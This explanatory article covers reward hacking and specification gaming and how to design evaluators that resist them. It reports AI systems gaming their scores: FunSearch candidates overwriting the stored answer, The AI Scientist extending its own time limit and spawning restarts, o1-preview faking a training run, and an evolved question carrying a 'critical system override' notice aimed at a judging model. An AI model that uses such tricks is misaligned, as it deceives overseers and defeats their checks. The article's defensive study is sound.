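# Telling genuine discoveries apart from exploits in optimized AI outputs

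## How one search produces both discoveries and exploits

Many well-known results in artificial intelligence (AI) come from optimization, in which a computer tries a very large number of possible answers, scores each one, and moves toward those that score best. People have used this method to play board games, repair software, control the plasma in a fusion reactor and construct mathematical objects. Sometimes the search returns a discovery, which is a new and correct result that people wanted, reached by acceptable means. It can also return an exploit, which scores well even though the claimed result is false, unwanted or reached by unacceptable means. Researchers also call this reward hacking or specification gaming. Discoveries and exploits both score highly, so the score alone is not enough to tell them apart.

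### The optimization loop

An optimizer proposes candidate answers. An evaluator, which can be a program, a trained model or a person, scores each one. The optimizer then keeps the best-scoring candidates, or adjusts itself to make similar ones more likely, and starts the next round from there.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes this decades-old procedure for evolutionary algorithms, which breed programs or simulated creatures roughly as a horse breeder breeds for speed. To evolve a gait for a legged robot, a researcher might score each controller by how far the robot walks before it falls, copy the best controllers with small random changes, and repeat. The search's specification is everything that determines what it optimizes for: the stated goal, the scoring rule, and the environment in which the candidates run, including its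 limits. Designers usually intend more than they write into the specification.

In reinforcement learning, the candidates are ways of behaving. An agent (the program that acts) takes actions in an environment, such as a game, and receives a number called the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into what it does. After each batch of trials, training adjusts the policy to make actions followed by high reward more likely. Over many batches, the policy moves toward whatever behavior collects the most reward in the long run.

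AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, went through this loop on a large scale. Go has about 10<sup>170</sup> possible positions, far too many to check one by one. DeepMind's web page *AlphaGo* describes two neural networks, one that selects moves and one that predicts the winner. The system first learned from games between human experts. According to *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), it then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself, and training reinforced the strategies that won. In a match, AlphaGo looked ahead along a small set of promising moves and played the one it rated most likely to win.

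In program search, the loop runs over computer code, and a large language model proposes the candidates. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, introduced an early system of this kind, FunSearch, and tried it on the cap set problem. The problem is to find the largest set of points with no three on a line, in an *n*-dimensional grid where each coordinate has three possible values. Mathematicians know the exact answer only up to six dimensions. The researchers wrote an evaluator that scores a set by its size, and a program skeleton that builds a set one point at a time, always adding the highest-priority point that does not complete a line. FunSearch had to supply only the priority function, which at the start gave every point the same value.

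In each round, the system draws two earlier priority functions from a database, favoring high scores, and pastes them into a prompt in order of score, followed by the heading of a third version. The language model writes the third version. Evaluators run it, discard it if it exceeds its time or memory limits or yields an invalid set, and otherwise store it with its score. The stock of programs improves while the language model stays the same. After on the order of a million samples, the search produced a function that builds a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any previously known.

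*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, rewrites whole files of code and needs only thousands of samples. The team mostly used it to evolve programs that search for a construction. Each program runs for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and receives the score of the best object it finds.

Despite these differences, the selection step in both program search and reinforcement learning receives no information about what the designers want except the score.

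### Move 37 and the boat race

In March 2016 in Seoul, AlphaGo won four of five games against Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles. Its 37th move in the second game was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally against an opponent's stone. Players learn to make this move on the third or fourth line from the edge of the board, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. DeepMind puts the chance of anyone playing the move at 1 in 10,000. David Silver, who was in Seoul with DeepMind's team, recalled in an interview that Go players suspected the operator had made a mistake. Marc Lanctot, who was watching in London, told Dharna and colleagues that he and the others in the room spent the next hour or two trying to work out what the plan might be. Hassabis recounts that the stone proved decisive about a hundred moves later.

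In December of the same year, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) described a reinforcement learning agent that played CoastRunners, a boat racing video game. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other players, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed that points would be a good enough measure of racing, so they used them as a proxy, a measurable quantity scored in place of what they wanted. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its path to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, its scores averaged 20 percent above those of human players and were higher than any possible by completing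 the course normally. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games, so anyone who looked only at the benchmark would have concluded that the agent raced better than people do.

Both training procedures reinforced whatever behavior had led to a higher score, whether or not a person would have recognized it as good play. In Go the score was based on winning, which was what DeepMind wanted, but in CoastRunners it was based on points, when OpenAI wanted the agent to finish the race.

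Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Specification gaming* that an agent's ingenuity yields something like Move 37 when the specification is right and gaming when it is wrong. Their main example of gaming is a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it. This is a failure only for someone who wants stacked blocks. For someone testing a learning algorithm, they add, it is a good sign, because the algorithm has found a new way to achieve the objective it was given.

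Judging the specification helps tell a discovery from an exploit only if that judgment doesn't depend on the result. If we call a specification wrong whenever its results disappoint, we have already judged the result, and the explanation adds little. This is hardly a problem for the two games, because one can compare each specification with its goal before seeing any result. The rules of Go define winning, and the CoastRunners scoring plainly left out the finish line.

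Discoveries and exploits are harder to tell apart when part of the goal is unstated. Dharna and colleagues describe a reinforcement learning controller that kept the plasma in a tokamak fusion reactor stable with the help of magnetic coils meant for another purpose. The physicists agreed that the strategy was new and were surprised that it worked at all. They also asked the team not to use it again, because the strain on the machine might break something. A human engineer would not have needed that warning, but the specification did not include it. Whether the result counts as a discovery depends on how much weight one gives to such unwritten requirements. Krakovna and colleagues accept that unexpected solutions lie on a spectrum and that nobody has an objective way to separate the desirable ones from the rest.

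They also expected correct specification to matter more as algorithms improve, since a very good algorithm can find an intricate way to exploit a slight error that a poorer one would never reach. This fits a later case in which Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to find a character called the Oracle, several levels down in the dungeon game NetHack. The agent appeared to succeed in an unprecedented 40 percent of attempts, but recordings showed that it had stayed on the first level to hunt a monster called the yellow mold. Eating the mold causes hallucinations, which make every monster on the screen keep changing its appearance at random. Often one of them eventually looked like the Oracle, and the reward function counted that as success. Earlier algorithms had not found this exploit in the same environment. The researchers suggested that their method explored more deeply and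 so met rarer parts of the game, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

### A faulty scoring rule or a gap in the environment

Exploits arise in two ways. The scoring rule may not match the goal, so a candidate can score points with legal moves that don't advance it. Or the scoring rule may be reasonable but the environment may have a flaw, such as a bug, a missing wall or a limit nobody thought to enforce.

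In the strategy game StarCraft II, agents have exploited both a flaw in the scoring rule and a flaw in the environment. Dharna and colleagues got both accounts from the researchers involved. Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues built a benchmark in which teams of agents fight small battles, and they rewarded damage to enemy units, including their shields. Units of one race, the Protoss, regenerate their shields, so the agents learned to spare these units, wait for the shields to recover, and shoot the shields down again, which let them collect rewards indefinitely. In experiments without such intermediate rewards, the reward climbed, and the team thought training was going as planned until they watched the battles. The agents had learned to run out of the area where the learning software controlled them, and the game's fairly competent built-in AI then took over and fought for them.

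Software repair shows the same split. GenProg, an evolutionary system that Lehman and colleagues discuss, scores candidate repairs by the tests they pass. Given a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order, it produced a program that always returned an empty list, which counted as in order. In other experiments, the score measured how closely a program's output matched the right answers, stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the test code then gave perfect scores to that candidate and all the others.

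The distinction matters mostly for choosing a repair. A faulty scoring rule calls for a change in what earns reward, while a gap calls for a bug fix or an explicit constraint. The distinction is not sharp, and the boat race fits both categories because either repair would have worked. Dharna and colleagues point out that, under the same scoring rule, the agent would probably not have gone in circles if the track had lacked a lagoon or the targets had been elsewhere. Krakovna and colleagues treat the case as a fault in the reward. Bonuses for intermediate steps can change which strategy is best unless each bonus equals the change in some measure of progress. Under such a rule, a boat that circles back to where it started loses what it gained.

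In program search, the gap can be in the evaluation itself, because the evaluator has to run the candidate programs. Alex Novikov, one of FunSearch's developers, told Dharna and colleagues that some candidates returned complex numbers where the scoring code expected ordinary ones, and that others altered global variables or their own input. In one case, the search found where the evaluator's correct answer was stored in memory and changed it to something easier to match. The team saw these exploits over time, not necessarily in the cap set runs, but the same method had found the 512-point set.

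### What collected anecdotes can show

Much of what is known about such episodes comes from two collections of first-hand accounts. For the first, Lehman and colleagues sent a call to mailing lists in their field and chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions. These anecdotes represent the work of more than 50 researchers. Most such stories had circulated only by word of mouth, since experimenters tended to see them as obstacles and fix the bug. The collection has four groups. The first two, misspecified scoring functions and bugs that the search exposed, correspond closely to the faulty rule and the gap. The other two contain solutions that exceeded what the experimenters thought possible and solutions that resemble ones found in nature. The sequel, by Dharna and colleagues, extends to machine learning as a whole and has 26 anecdotes from the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are newly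 documented, and the rest come from interviews, papers and other public accounts.

One well-documented exploit proves that exploits can happen. Similar exploits have come from unrelated methods, so the tendency is evidently not specific to one algorithm. In 1994 Karl Sims selected simulated creatures for speed over the ground, and they evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over. Reinforcement learning later produced closely related tricks in another simulator. An evolutionary algorithm produced a gait in which a six-legged robot moved upside down without using its feet, and a humanoid trained with reinforcement learning slid along on its hips.

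The collections cannot show how often exploits occur. Nobody counted the searches that ran without incident, so there is no total to divide by. The selection was also skewed, since the call for the 2026 collection asked for stories in which AI surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and the 2018 collection is described in its own text as a "greatest hits". Neither could include an exploit that nobody noticed. Lehman and colleagues write that a mismatch between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected is likely the most common surprise in their field. Their experience gives that judgment some weight, but 32 chosen stories could not establish it. The mix of exploits and discoveries in either collection also cannot be used to estimate the mix among the high-scoring results of a new search.

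## Deciding what counts as a discovery

Since a score cannot settle whether a result is a discovery, a team has to decide what would. It should do this in writing before anyone looks at the results, because an impressive score or an attractive idea makes it tempting to adjust the standard. For each of four questions, the team can write down in advance what would count as a yes:

1. Does the claimed result hold? GenProg's "repaired" sorting program did not sort anything, since it always returned an empty list.
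2. Is it what the designers wanted? The boat in CoastRunners really earned its points, but OpenAI wanted it to finish the race.
3. Were the means and side effects acceptable? A correct and useful result may still damage equipment or depend on something the candidate should not have touched.
4. Is it new? The team should say whether it means new to itself, to its field or to anyone.

A high-scoring result that fails any of the first three questions is an exploit. One that lacks only novelty is a rediscovery, which is legitimate and can be good evidence that a search works. In the interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, David Silver recalled that a later program, AlphaGo Zero, spent 40 days playing against itself and arrived at the corner sequences that human players had refined over a very long time. It then dropped some of them for sequences nobody had known, which top players now study.

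### What the formal definitions require

A mathematical definition of an exploit would leave less to judgment. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proposed the first one for reinforcement learning. They compare the proxy with the true reward, an ideal scoring rule that captures exactly what the designers want. Write *J*(π) for the total reward that a policy π earns on average. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

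*J*<sub>proxy</sub>(π) < *J*<sub>proxy</sub>(π′) and *J*<sub>true</sub>(π) > *J*<sub>true</sub>(π′).

A proxy is unhackable if no switch from one policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

In their example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room at 1, so the true reward is the number of clean rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning just the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner prefers two clean rooms to one. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom at 1 each is unhackable as long as the robot picks a fixed set of rooms. Raising the proxy score then requires cleaning at least one more of those two rooms, which adds at least 1 to the true reward, and skipping the kitchen loses at most 1.

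Getting the values slightly wrong can also make a proxy hackable. If the three rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that assigns 1 to each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone, even though the two are worth only 2.5 together.

Even the unhackable proxies in this example fail once the robot may act at random. When the owner values all rooms equally and the proxy ignores the kitchen, a robot that cleans the attic and kitchen every day scores 1 a day on the proxy, though its work is worth 2. A robot that cleans the attic and bedroom on a random 60 percent of days, and does nothing on the others, averages 1.2 a day on both the proxy and the owner's measure. The second robot therefore ranks higher under the proxy, even though its work is worth less to the owner.

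Skalse and colleagues prove that proxies are normally hackable. If policies can be random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The argument is simplest for policies that can remember what they did earlier. Suppose a proxy is unhackable and both rewards distinguish between at least some policies. Then one policy is best by both measures and another is worst by both. If a biased coin chooses between these two at the start, changing its bias gives mixtures that range smoothly from worst to best on both measures.

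Any other policy matches one of these mixtures on true reward and one of them on proxy reward. If those were two different mixtures, a mixture halfway between them would score higher than the policy on one measure and lower on the other, which would make the proxy hackable. So they must be the same mixture. Since this holds for every policy, the two measures rank all policies alike.

The problem remains even if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. For a finite set of policies, less trivial unhackable proxies always exist, but the proof uses the true reward to construct them.

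Skalse and colleagues call their standard "arguably too strict". A proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, including policies that no search would ever reach. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable if the robot would earn less by solving climate change than by washing dishes, though it is very unlikely to come across that option in training. They also stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. The definition gives a team good reason to check any high score from a proxy, but it does not distinguish discoveries from exploits, because it classifies scoring rules rather than results.

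*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in a way that applies to a particular policy. The definition uses a reference policy, which the paper calls the base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A reward function counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward across the situations and actions that arise under the reference policy. This excludes rewards that were never sensible, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does.

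One of their tests used a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share a highway with human drivers. The true reward was the negative of all vehicles' total commute time, and the proxy was average speed. When the cars drove much as people do, higher average speeds went with shorter commutes. After training on the proxy alone, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic sped up while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from about −2,300 under the reference policy to about −57,000.

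This definition fits the clear cases well, and it does not penalize a policy merely for being strange. Move 37 was far from ordinary human play, but it helped AlphaGo win. But the threshold lets some exploits through. A policy that gets half its score from a loophole does not count as hacking if it still does better than the reference policy. In program search, the natural reference is the starting program, which may be deliberately trivial, as FunSearch's was. A candidate can improve on such a program and still have an inflated score.

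Both definitions depend on the true reward, which practitioners rarely have. The definition by Skalse and colleagues requires knowing how the true reward ranks every pair of policies. The one by Laidlaw and colleagues requires less, but a team still needs a reference policy and the true reward of both that policy and the optimized one. Laidlaw (2025) acknowledged in a talk about the work, *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, that the reference policy may be only the behavior a designer had in mind.

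Researchers can supply a true reward when they build the environment themselves. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) uses a small simulated world with a deliberate gap between proxy and true reward, so that researchers can measure exactly how a remedy affects the gap. Outside such worlds, even the substitutes for a true reward are imperfect. For language models trained on human preferences, Laidlaw and colleagues used a large learned reward model as the "true" reward and a smaller one as the proxy. They did not train a policy on the large model because they found that enough optimization could hack it too.

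*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) uses a looser working definition that does not refer to the true reward. Under this definition, a model has gamed its specification if it does something that scores highly and that its developers or users did not intend. Applying the definition requires knowing what they intended, which the researchers made possible by planting a fault in some of their tests. In one, a programming problem comes with a unit test that expects a wrong answer, so any program that passes every test counts as gaming. In another, the file describing one of several tasks is empty, and a model games the test if it submits an acceptable-looking answer without mentioning that the description is missing.

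A team with an unexpected result has no planted fault to look for and no true reward to check the result against. The four questions are less precise than either formal definition, but the team can investigate each one separately, with whatever evidence it has.

### The tokamak controller

The tokamak controller shows that a result can be true, wanted and new and still be an exploit. Physicists at the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne had spent years refining the controllers that hold plasma in their tokamak, and DeepMind's researchers wanted to know whether reinforcement learning could do the same job. Martin Riedmiller, one of the project's leaders, recalled in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that the first successful agent kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had not thought possible.

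The controller used a new strategy to hold the plasma stable, as the team had asked, both in simulation and on the real machine. It failed only on the third question, because its unusual use of magnetic coils strained the machine. The researchers then removed those coils from the agent's control and retrained it, and the new agent managed the plasma without straining the machine.

In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) list several interesting behaviors of their controllers, including driving the plasma current with a varying mix of two kinds of coil that existing designs typically keep strictly separate. This use of the coils was unusual but not a fault in itself. Unconventional control becomes a problem when it causes harm that the operators would not accept.

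Whether a result counts as a discovery also depends on the exact claim. It would be false to say that the controller was fit for regular use on that reactor, but the narrower claim that those coils can stabilize a plasma was true, and physicists might reasonably want to know it. A team should therefore write down its claim, including the intended use, before judging whether a result supports it.

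### The entangled state that seemed impossible

In Mario Krenn's search for new quantum experiments, a result that looked like an error turned out to be sound. Krenn was studying entanglement, a link between particles that leaves their properties undecided but correlated. He gave Dharna and colleagues the example of two photons entangled in three dimensions, which could both be red, both be green or both be blue, with all three possibilities present at once. In 2014 he wrote a program that assembled virtual experiments at random from the equipment in his laboratory, computed the quantum state each would produce, and reported those with the kind of entanglement he wanted. It also saved successful setups as components for later ones.

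Krenn let the program use two crystals, each able to produce a pair of photons entangled in three dimensions. He expected the two together to reach at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* (2020) reports that the search ran for roughly 50,000 processor-hours and found states with 21 different entanglement structures. Twenty stayed within the expected limit, and one reached ten dimensions.

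Krenn had assumed that each crystal would contribute one pair of photons. In the program's setup, all four photons came from either the first crystal or the second, in a superposition of the two possibilities. The photons' paths made them appear to have passed through both crystals, so their origin became another property that could be entangled. After several days of discussion with his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, Krenn found that the setup relied on a technique that Zou, Wang and Mandel had introduced in 1991. He had not known about the technique, and it was not in the program's toolbox.

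The physicists could explain the result with known physics and extend the idea by hand to many other cases. This was the main evidence against a bug in the simulator, which would have been a reasonable first guess. They set out the principle in *Entanglement by Path Identity* (2016), and *Experimental High-Dimensional Entanglement by Path Identity* (2019) reported a laboratory realization. The experiment tested the principle rather than the original ten-dimensional setup, but it still makes a simulator error much less likely.

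The result was also what Krenn wanted, since he was looking for more complex entanglement, and the means were acceptable. He described the program as having overcome "the limit that I imposed", but the limit he had imposed was the two crystals, and nine dimensions was his prediction of what they could do. The program exceeded that prediction using only the two crystals. Teams would do well to record limits and predictions separately, because a candidate that breaks a limit has used unacceptable means, while one that exceeds a prediction only needs a closer check of its result.

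Novelty is harder to settle. The program rediscovered a technique more than twenty years old, but according to Krenn, nobody had connected it with quantum entanglement before, so that application was new. Further results came from people studying what the program had found. They counted the ways to combine one, two, three and four photon sources and got 1, 1, 6 and 6,240, a sequence already known in graph theory, the mathematics of networks. Physicists now use graphs to reason about such experiments and design new ones.

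### Can a team know in advance what it wants?

People often work out what they wanted only after they see a result, which may be unavoidable in a search for surprises. Dharna and colleagues write that researchers explicitly want "discoveries we could not specify in advance". Krenn's group kept its objectives broad for this reason. When it searched for quantum gates, the basic operations in a quantum computer, it used criteria that a wrong answer could also meet, because experience had shown that people could turn a nearly correct answer into a full solution.

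Degrave and colleagues likewise recommend a "minimally specified" reward, which lets the algorithm choose how to reach the goal. To hold two separate plasmas in the reactor at once, they rewarded the controller for keeping each one in position while raising its current, but did not specify their shapes. The controller held both for the full 200 milliseconds of the experiment.

This freedom can make it unclear whether a result is what the designers wanted. When Degrave and colleagues asked only for a steady position and current, their system made the plasma less elongated, which removed an instability that elongated plasmas have. This neatly solved the problem they had posed, but elongated plasmas hold heat better, and a physicist who wanted an elongated plasma but hadn't specified it could call the same result an evasion.

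A team can still leave the solution open and record what it would refuse. Degrave and colleagues did this for some operational limits, including the maximum current in a coil. If a policy broke one during training, the simulation stopped and the policy received a large penalty. A similar list can name equipment, data and files that are off limits, and results that would be worthless whatever their score. The mechanical strain could have been on such a list, since the physicists knew before they saw the result that using the coils that way was bad for the machine.

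Laidlaw and colleagues point out that such constraints shift the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing the constraints. No list will be complete, and one that is too long can also do harm. If Krenn had told his program to discard every state above nine dimensions as an error, he would have lost his most important finding. A team is safer excluding what it would refuse under any circumstances than what it believes to be impossible.

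When a result exposes a missing requirement, the team can add it, record when and why, and apply it to every other candidate, including its favorites. An existing safety rule or established engineering practice is good evidence that the requirement isn't just an excuse to dismiss an unwelcome result. Such evidence is easier to find for requirements that rule out harmful side effects than for those that define the goal. If a team realizes only afterwards that it wanted an elongated plasma, it should accept that the controller met its original specification and revise the specification.

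### What "reward hacking" refers to

Teams that record their standards in advance also need to agree on their terms, and researchers disagree about how broadly to use "reward hacking". *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates two phenomena that share the name. One is misspecified-reward exploitation, in which training reinforces unwanted behavior because the reward function scores it highly, as in the boat race. The other is task gaming, in which a model cheats on a task described to it in words. For example, METR, an organization that tests AI models, asked OpenAI's o1-preview to speed up a script that further trains a model. After several failed attempts, o1-preview made the script copy an existing model and add random noise to imitate the effect of training.

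Reward hacking and cheating on tasks can each occur without the other. A reward that favors flattery can make a model sycophantic even if the model never cheats on a task. Training a model on documents about reward hacking can lead it to cheat even if no faulty reward has reinforced cheating. The post recommends using "reward hacking" only for the effects of a faulty training reward, partly because fixing the reward may do little about cheating that has another cause.

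METR prefers the broad use of "reward hacking". In a footnote quoted in the comments on *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, it says that models aren't rewarded for their scores on its tests, and it treats cheating on those tests as evidence of what earlier training rewarded. The post's author replies that earlier training is one of several plausible causes. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues acknowledge both uses and call the behavior "specification gaming" when it occurs after training.

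The dispute matters most for finding out why a model cheats and how to stop it. A team can judge a single result without settling the dispute, because a script that only imitates training is useless whether or not anyone ever used its score to train a model.

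## Writing the evaluator before the search starts

An optimizer can select for a written standard only if the evaluator tests for it. Once a team has decided what would count as a discovery, it has to code as much of that standard as it can, and it should expect the search to find the places where the code and the standard differ.

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the system slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 problems, matched it on 36, and fell short on the rest. The team also described a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search found loopholes in the setup instead of genuine solutions. Some loopholes arose because a condition had to hold everywhere but the evaluator tested it only at sample points.

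### Exact checks in place of approximate ones

Terence Tao's blog post *math discovery at scale* (2025) describes one such failure from the same project. The team wanted polygons in which every corner has four other corners at equal distances from it. Computers usually store numbers to a limited number of digits (floating-point arithmetic), so the evaluator accepted distances that were nearly equal. AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place, which made the differences between distances too small for the evaluator to detect. Tao recommends exact arithmetic, or interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range certain to contain it. Where uncertainty remains, the evaluator should compute the score from the worst case.

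Sampling causes a similar problem. Suppose a function must be non-negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks it at 101 points with spacing *h* = 0.01. The function cos(2π*x*/*h*) equals 1 at every grid point and −1 halfway between grid points, so the evaluator accepts it even though it is negative on half the interval. A finer grid would catch this function but not a faster wave whose period matches the new spacing.

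A limit on the function's slope lets the evaluator rule out negative values between grid points. If the function never rises or falls more steeply than *L*, it can drop at most *Lh*/2 below the nearest grid value, because no point is farther than *h*/2 from a grid point. The function is therefore non-negative everywhere if every grid value is at least *Lh*/2. The cosine's steepest slope is 2π/*h*, or about 628, which makes *Lh*/2 equal to π. Its grid values are only 1, so the stricter check rejects it.

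The evaluator has to work out *L* from the function's formula, or impose one limit on all candidates. It should not accept a candidate's own value of *L*. It also cannot estimate the slope from neighboring grid values, because for the cosine those values are all equal and the estimate would be zero.

Tao's team used the same kind of worst-case reasoning on the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest flat shape that can get around a right-angled corner in a corridor. AlphaEvolve described the sofa's path as a list of positions at separate moments, so the sofa could have passed through a wall between those moments. The evaluator therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor at all times. With this rule, AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best possible shape, known as Gerver's sofa, and found new designs for a three-dimensional version.

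A team can also restrict candidates to a form that a program can check completely. In the first problem that Georgiev and colleagues attempted, AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the function's integrals numerically. The search always found a highly irregular function whose integrals were estimated wrongly, which gave it an impossibly high score. They write that they would now allow only bounded step functions with fixed step widths. A finite list of heights fully describes such a function, so it has no behavior between sample points that the evaluator could miss. Step functions can still give good answers. On a related problem, where the best lower bound had been about 0.902, AlphaEvolve reached 0.961 with a step function of 50,000 parts.

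### Types, edge cases and empty solutions

Even an exact formula gives a wrong score if the candidate returns something the formula wasn't written to handle. Novikov, the FunSearch developer, told Dharna and colleagues that searches over executable code seem especially prone to exploits, probably more than searches over restricted kinds of objects. FunSearch candidates returned complex numbers, and they also returned identical vectors, which triggered an edge case in the reward function.

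*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. One mathematician reported that the system had created a new type of list and redefined its length. An evaluator that checks the length of such a list gets whatever number the candidate's code returns. Evaluators can prevent this by accepting only plain data. For example, the candidate can write its answer as text, and the evaluator can convert that text into its own ordinary lists and numbers before scoring the answer.

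The evaluator should then check the number of entries, their type and their range. The wording of the range check matters because most programming languages have a special value, "not a number", for the results of undefined calculations, and every size comparison with it is false. A rule that rejects any value below zero therefore lets it through, while a rule that accepts only values of at least zero rejects it.

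Some candidates return valid data that leaves out most of the work. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied tools similar to AlphaEvolve to ten problems in computer systems. One task was to spread a language model's components, called experts, evenly over a set of graphics processors. A candidate achieved a very good balance by giving 97 percent of the experts zero weight. The researchers then required at least one copy of every expert.

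They argue that their field suits this kind of search because correctness is usually easy to check, for instance by confirming that a scheduler has scheduled every task. The expert case supports this only in part, because the check was easy to write but nobody thought to write it until a candidate showed it was missing. A team can reduce such surprises before a search by listing what every valid answer must preserve and asking how an empty, constant or repetitive answer would score.

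The evaluator also needs a rule for answers that break a constraint. If it subtracts a penalty, the search will favor breaking the constraint whenever doing so raises the score by more than the penalty. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, recommends much larger penalties and, if the problem persists, an instruction that solutions that violate the constraint are invalid whatever their score. Outright rejection is safer, but it doesn't show the search which invalid answers are close to valid ones.

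One of the mathematicians in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues faced this choice when trying to slice every edge of a shape with as few hyperplanes (flat cuts in many dimensions) as possible. A score that counted only complete solutions gave the search too little guidance. Partial credit for slicing most of the edges would have helped, but the mathematician warned that "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case". The AlphaEvolve team suggested a fairly high penalty for each missed edge, which would let the search pass through incomplete solutions while still favoring complete ones. In such cases the evaluator can also report the best score with no violations, and a team can base its claims on that score alone.

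### Separating the candidate from the scoring code

The FunSearch candidates that altered their own inputs or the stored correct answer could do so because they had access to data they should not have been able to change. Better scoring formulas would not have stopped them. The straightforward remedy is to run each candidate in a separate process, with a copy of the input and no reference answers. The evaluator then compares the returned data with an answer that the candidate's process cannot reach.

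Time and memory limits should also be outside the candidate's control. Dharna and colleagues describe The AI Scientist, a system that writes and runs its own machine learning experiments. Its developers gave each experiment two hours. When one ran over, the system sometimes edited the code to extend the limit, in one case to four hours. In another run, it added a command that made the script restart itself repeatedly until it crashed. Editing the code would not have extended the time limit if the surrounding system had enforced it, and a limit on the number of processes would have contained the restarts.

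Google Cloud recommends several cheaper checks:

- Before running a program, reject it if it uses any of a list of risky Python features, such as those that run text as code or give access to the operating system.
- Run the evolved function twice on the same input and require the same output.
- Check the running time, since a function that finishes in microseconds has probably memorized the answer.
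- Keep the scoring code in a separate file that the language model cannot see.

Each of these checks has gaps. A program can redefine the length of a list without using any of the forbidden features. A legitimate method that relies on random numbers fails the repeat test unless the evaluator fixes the random seed. An unusually fast function may be good, so a short running time is a better reason to inspect the code than to reject it. Hiding the scoring code makes loopholes harder to find but does not remove them, and some of FunSearch's exploits relied on guesswork. Novikov recalls candidates that called functions in imported libraries whose purpose had been guessed from the functions' names.

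Sometimes the candidate needs access to the scoring rule. AlphaEvolve's search programs, for example, have to score many constructions to find a good one. The team can give each program a copy of the scoring function, but the evaluator should ignore any score the program reports and recompute it from the final construction.

If the evaluator is a language model, the candidate can influence it through text. In one system that Dharna and colleagues discuss, a language model wrote programming puzzles and a second one labeled the skills each puzzle required. The first model began adding comments that described its simple scripts as needing advanced skills, and the second copied those descriptions into its labels. The developers fixed this by removing the comments from the code they showed the second model. That fix would not help where the candidate's text is what is being judged. A reader's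 comment on Tao's post quotes an AlphaEvolve experiment with logic puzzles in which an evolved question earned a perfect score. The question included a "critical system override" notice and an order for a weaker language model to tell the truth.

### Restricting what the search may edit

Program-search tools can let the language model rewrite a whole file or only a marked part of it. Cheng and colleagues found that full rewrites made exploits more frequent and more subtle. In a task about placing AI models on graphics processors, a full rewrite deleted the variable that held the memory limit. The new program caught the resulting error and kept running, so the limit no longer had an effect. In another task, the search was supposed to improve only the function that chose routes for sending data between clouds. Full rewrites let it leave out some of the data, which cut the apparent cost by 90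 percent.

With restricted edits, the memory limit could have stayed outside the editable part, so the search could not have deleted it. These cases show how wider permission leads to exploits, but two examples are too few to establish how much more often it does so. Both exploits also depended on a weak evaluator. An evaluator that kept its own copy of the memory limit and checked that all the data had arrived would have caught them even with full rewrites. Restricted edits also don't prevent a permitted function from returning a bad answer, such as zero weight for most of the experts.

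The restriction also makes it harder for the search to find a program with a very different structure, and the discovery may be such a program. Cheng and colleagues suggest starting with restricted edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety. Before that switch, they advise removing from the file any code that does not need to evolve. Google Cloud adds that the evaluator should compare the file with the original to confirm that nothing outside the editable block has changed.

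### Trial runs and an AI critic

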